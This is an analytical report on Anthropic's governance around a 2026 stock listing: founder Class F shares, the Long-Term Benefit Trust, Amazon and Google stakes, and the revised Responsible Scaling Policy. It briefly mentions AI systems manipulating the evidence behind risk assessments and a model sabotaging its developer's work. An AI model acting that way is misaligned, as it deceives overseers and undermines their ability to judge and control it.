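The founders could threaten to leave. That would be a serious threat, since Altman's return to OpenAI showed how hard it can be for a board to remove a leader whom the company needs. But a founder who quits can lose their place in the Founder LLC, and if five left without successors, the Class F share would end 90 days later. Changing the Trust might therefore be easier for them.

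### If the founders and employees want to change the Trust

The rule that Stein-Perlman found would make this difficult. The founders would start with 50.1% of the general vote and need another 34.9 points to reach 85%, which is about 70% of all Class A votes. They own some Class A shares, but they would still need the support of many other investors. The employees' Class E stock would not help, because it carries no general vote. The founders would also need the support of six of the seven directors.

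If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can change the Trust together, Anthropic must have adopted a different rule for the listing. Other accounts of Class E stock are consistent with that. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says the stock carries a vote on "specified protections." *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026), a Reuters story about an earlier report in The Information, says employees would have tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Neither article shows that the founders' and employees' votes are enough to change the Trust.

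Requiring employee approval could be a real check, because the founders would have to defend their plan to the people who build the models, some of whom may have joined because of Anthropic's safety promises. But the employees work for the founders, and many own shares that could lose value if the Trust delayed a product. Fried and Reiter cite an argument in the *Harvard Law Review* that employees paid in shares will care more about profit than about a social mission. Anthropic's employees also lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor. This stops a rival's staff from voting on Anthropic's governance, but also takes the vote away from someone who leaves for another AI company in protest.

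### For and against founder control

The main argument for the Class F share is that the Trust protects only a majority of the board. Without the founders' votes, outside investors could fill the other three seats and perhaps gather enough support to weaken the Trust. The draft filing calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." It also says Anthropic chose not to develop image and video generators, which would have sold well, so it could use its computing power for research and safety. Sharing control among seven people is safer than giving it to one, since a founder who changed their mind about safety would have to persuade at least three others.

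Founder control is also common, and it hasn't obviously hurt investors. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while companies with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not have caused the difference, because investors may accept weak voting rights only from companies they already expect to do well.

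But the Class F share keeps out investors who want more caution as well as those who want less. Ya Libnan gives the example of Meta, which resisted shareholder activists on children's safety for years and agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over the issue. Stockholders who thought Anthropic was becoming careless would be just as easy to outvote.

The founders also have a large financial stake in the decisions that the Trust is supposed to oversee. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL said was expected before the listing, that stake would be worth about $20 billion. They have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, which the Class F share lets them do without losing control, but each would still have about $4 billion.

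The most serious objection is that the Trust may not bind the people it oversees. If the founders and employees can rewrite it, they can respond to a decision they dislike by weakening the Trust. They might never need to, because trustees who know the founders can do this may avoid electing directors who would oppose them. Outsiders would see only that the Trust and management always seemed to agree.

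## Whether the structure can withstand investors and competition

Votes and board seats give formal control of a company, but anyone whose money, computing power, business or labor it cannot easily lose has leverage over it, even without a vote. Amazon and Google have no say in choosing Anthropic's directors, but they own more than a quarter of its shares, rent it computing power and sell its models to their own customers.

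### Amazon's and Google's investments

Amazon invested $1.25 billion in Anthropic in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024, according to alimcforever, an unsigned online compilation, and its total reached $8 billion by the end of 2025. In April 2026 it promised up to $25 billion more, with $5 billion at once and the rest tied to commercial milestones. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, puts Amazon's total at the listing at about $18 billion. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites a July filing in which Amazon reported that $15 billion of the promised money was still unpaid, which fits that total.

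Google had invested about $23 billion in Anthropic before the listing. Fortune (2026) reported that Google committed up to $40 billion in April, $10 billion immediately and $30 billion on milestones. According to Zinner, $20 billion of Google's financing was still available just before the listing, so Google had probably paid $20 billion under the April deal and about $3 billion in earlier years. At the listing, seven technology companies, including Google, paid Anthropic a total of $26 billion for nonvoting Class N shares. Google bought about $10 billion of them, which counted toward its existing commitment and left $10 billion for Anthropic to draw on later if it meets the conditions.

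| | Amazon | Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invested before the listing | About $18 billion | About $23 billion |
| Bought at the listing | Nothing, though some of its notes became shares | About $10 billion |
| Stake after the listing | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Value at the $83 offer price | About $161 billion | About $147 billion |
| Financing still on offer | $15 billion, as of July | $10 billion |
| Anthropic's minimum spending with it | $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |

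Contracts limit how far Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic can grow. Google may not own more than 15%, and it would own about 14% if its last $10 billion were drawn at the offer price. Amazon would own 23.6% if it converted all its remaining notes into shares, but it can convert them only while it holds no more than 12% of Anthropic. That limit is presumably based on a broader count of shares than the one that gives Amazon 14.6%.

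### Suppliers that are also sellers and rivals

Anthropic called Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner when it announced its May 2026 funding round. It had just signed agreements for up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and another five gigawatts of Google's own AI chips. Anthropic owes both companies minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Spread evenly, these come to about $28 billion a year, roughly two-fifths of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

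The cloud companies also bring Anthropic customers. Lichtenberg reports that about 44% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023. These companies keep a fee and can see Anthropic's prices on their platforms, and Google sells its Gemini models to many of the same businesses. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the cloud companies might put their own computing needs, or those of competitors they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's.

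This leverage may not push Anthropic to hurry. If the company held back a finished model for three months, Amazon and Google would still collect their minimum payments, and Google might win some customers for Gemini. But both would lose marketplace fees, and their shares might fall in value. The milestone payments create the clearest pressure to hurry, because a delay that slowed Anthropic's growth could also hold up its financing. Zinner notes that suppliers have contractual rights over financing, deliveries and unpaid rent, but that this does not show anyone has used those rights to apply pressure.

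Competition regulators examined these partnerships when they were much smaller. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority closed its inquiries in 2024, after finding that Amazon's deal fell below the thresholds in UK merger law and that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported that partnerships of this kind could give cloud companies consultation and control rights and access to sensitive information, and could make it expensive for AI developers to switch suppliers. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Lina Khan, who opened the American inquiry as the commission's chair, said in the week of the listing that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Both agencies were investigating competition, so their findings are little help in predicting who would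 win an argument over safety.

### Five conditions for restraint

A racing incentive is the pressure to develop or release models sooner, or with fewer precautions, because rivals will otherwise gain ground. Anthropic's structure can hold that pressure in check only if five things are true:

1. Directors learn of a danger in time.
2. They have authority over the decision.
3. They are willing to bear the cost.
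4. Staff, investors and suppliers cannot reverse them.
5. Restraint by one company reduces the danger.

### Whether directors learn of a danger in time

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report on its models every three to six months and to giving the board and the Trust a roadmap of planned safety work. These documents should keep directors informed about slow-moving problems, but Anthropic can finish and release a model between two reports. In that case, directors would have to rely on tests before the release and on the board's safety committee asking about them.

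Some dangers might not show up in the tests, and directors can't act on a danger that the company's researchers have missed. The policy says that advanced AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, and that Anthropic would then have to consider whether those systems had manipulated the evidence.

### Who decides on a release

Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he didn't think he had seen "any explicit mandate" in Anthropic's prospectus to defer to the board on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. The board can still overrule or replace the chief executive, but it has to choose to step in.

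Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment on whether a risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). The one exception is when Anthropic wants to release a model that could help attackers, and its main justification is that rivals' models already create much of the same risk. The board and the Trust must then both approve the Risk Report.

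This gives the trustees a direct say when a racing company would be most tempted to excuse itself. It is probably their most useful power over releases, but someone has to decide whether a report relies "heavily" on the comparison with rivals, and managers could avoid a vote by writing the report differently. Anthropic can also revise the voluntary policy that grants this power.

The Trust may also have less control of the board than its four of seven seats suggest. Sharma reports that the charter proposed for the listing added approval requirements to one of those four seats. If management or the founders can withhold that approval, the trustees can be sure of filling only three seats with their own choices.

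OpenAI has put more in writing than Anthropic has. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that allows its Safety and Security Committee to halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds. The committee sits within the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and is a nonvoting observer on the commercial company's board.

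A majority of Anthropic's board could also order a delay. Under OpenAI's arrangement, though, nobody would need to argue during a crisis about whether the committee had the right to order one. A written commitment to a state official is also harder to drop than a company policy. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, or a designated substitute still makes ordinary decisions about releasing models, and many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, an emerita law professor at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that with such an overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

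### Whether they would pay for a delay

Sharma suggests that a board should ask its finance chief to model a 90-day delay before approving any launch. By a rough estimate, Anthropic can afford such a delay. Its contractual commitments for the twelve months after September 2026 average about $17 billion per 90 days. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion when it filed for the listing, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion of the money it then raised. Anthropic would also keep earning revenue from its existing models during the delay.

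A longer pause would hurt Anthropic much more, mainly because of what rivals would do in the meantime. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because its models were weaker than OpenAI's, which suggests that customers notice such a gap within months. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to speed up its own AI research, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. A director who accepted that plan could support a short delay but still believe that a year's pause would end the company.

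The trustees have no shares to lose, so they should find it easier than most people to accept these costs. But they act through directors, who may own stock and who have spent their careers making organizations grow. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals," and the same is true of the trustees' choice of directors.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

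On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Many employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about safety, had led to the dismissal. The episode therefore tested whether a board with full legal authority could enforce an unpopular decision, rather than whether it could stop a dangerous model.

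*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, offers an explanation that draws on the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used "amoral drift" for the way listed companies lose their social commitments. In their model, a bidder offers to buy a company and make it more profitable by dropping those commitments. Each small stockholder knows that their own decision to sell will not change the outcome, so even those who care about the commitments sell. Boards expect this and drop the commitments before a bid is made.

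OpenAI had protected itself against stockholders, but not against what the chapter calls "superstakeholders," the employees and suppliers who are owed a share of future profits and whom the company cannot do without. OpenAI's employees held valuable equity that they had few chances to sell. After the board fired Altman, outside investors pulled out of share purchases and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, promised jobs to all of its employees. Altman had said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. The board could have kept Altman out, but it might have been left governing a company without employees. The chapter admits that this account is partly speculation.

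Nobody can take over Anthropic without the founders' Class F share, which closes off the route that Hart and Zingales described. Outside investors would also struggle to take the trustees to court. Sharma found that investors can enforce the trust agreement only if they hold at least 10% of a defined pool of voting shares for a year and throughout the lawsuit. Amazon's and Google's nonvoting shares presumably do not count. However, the founders' company has a separate right to enforce the agreement, so the trustees could face a lawsuit from the people they oversee.

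Anthropic's staff and suppliers have more leverage than its outside stockholders. But Anthropic buys computing power from several companies, so no single supplier has as much leverage over it as Microsoft had over OpenAI. Its employees can now sell shares on a public market, so they have less reason to fear that a boardroom fight will leave their savings tied up in shares they can't sell. A three-month delay to a release is also unlikely to make them resign.

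The structure seems strong enough to support a delay that management can live with, but it might fail if management refused to accept one. The directors' last resort would be to dismiss Dario Amodei, which would put them in much the same position as OpenAI's board after it fired Sam Altman. Employees might follow Amodei to Google or Amazon, which have their own AI laboratories. If everyone knows that the board cannot safely fire him, its orders carry less weight.

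The chapter suggests paying staff partly according to safety results, with a body like the Trust judging those results. This would weaken the share price's influence on them, but safety is hard to measure, and some harms may appear only years after the shares have been paid out.

### Dropping the pledge to pause

The first version of the RSP, in 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which said the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

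Version 3.0 replaced that commitment on February 24, 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations alone, but promises to stay in line with them when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor reported an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

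It is not clear what the board and the Trust did about this. The 2023 rules required the board to consult the Trust first, but no objection from the trustees is publicly known. The Trust's directors were not yet a majority of the board. Kingston, in a forum discussion of the Trust, cites Anthropic's announcement of that majority on April 14, seven weeks after the revision. This is therefore weak evidence about what the present board would do, but Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise without visible resistance from the body meant to protect its mission.

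Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, is the fourth update since February. It repeats the same reasoning about rivals but redefines some of the dangers. In February, the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team. By July, a model had to be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. That test is harder to meet, but the new version also covers weapons about as harmful as COVID-19, while the old one referred to damage far beyond that.

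### Whether one company's restraint helps

Anthropic argues in its defense that the total risk depends on every developer. If it paused while others carried on, it says, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research. The same reasoning supports its older claim that commercial success serves the mission. Morley and colleagues wrote that the company hoped to achieve "both profit and the public good."

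The argument is sound in some cases. If three rivals are about to release equally dangerous models, holding back a fourth may achieve little. But when Anthropic dropped the pledge, it acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen," so it could have kept the pledge and added an exception for such cases. Every developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, nobody pauses. Some risks also come mainly from a company's own models. Thieves might steal an especially capable model, or the model might sabotage its developer's work. Delaying it would reduce those risks whatever rivals did. Anthropic's decision to hold back its most capable model until it had better safeguards suggests that it sometimes agrees.

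According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think the revision broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth much. This is a real setback for Anthropic, which hoped to set an example that rivals would follow, because a promise that lasts only until competition gets serious sets a poor one.

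Despite this dispute, Anthropic and its academic critics both favor oversight from outside the company. Tallarita's *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), which draws lessons from the OpenAI crisis, concludes that even the most creative corporate governance cannot be "a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks" (quoted in Board Agenda). The *Harvard Law Review* chapter likewise advises citizens who take the threat seriously not to leave it to private arrangements, since investors and staff who dismiss the risk can go to a less careful company. Anthropic's policy says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough.

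They differ over what a company should do until such rules exist. Tallarita thought good governance could help during the transition, which is a reason to keep and strengthen the Trust. Fan and Nguyen, writing in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, propose changing corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. If such committees could halt releases, each company would have less reason to fear that caution would only help its rivals. But American corporate law would not bind developers in other countries, so some of the incentive to race would remain.
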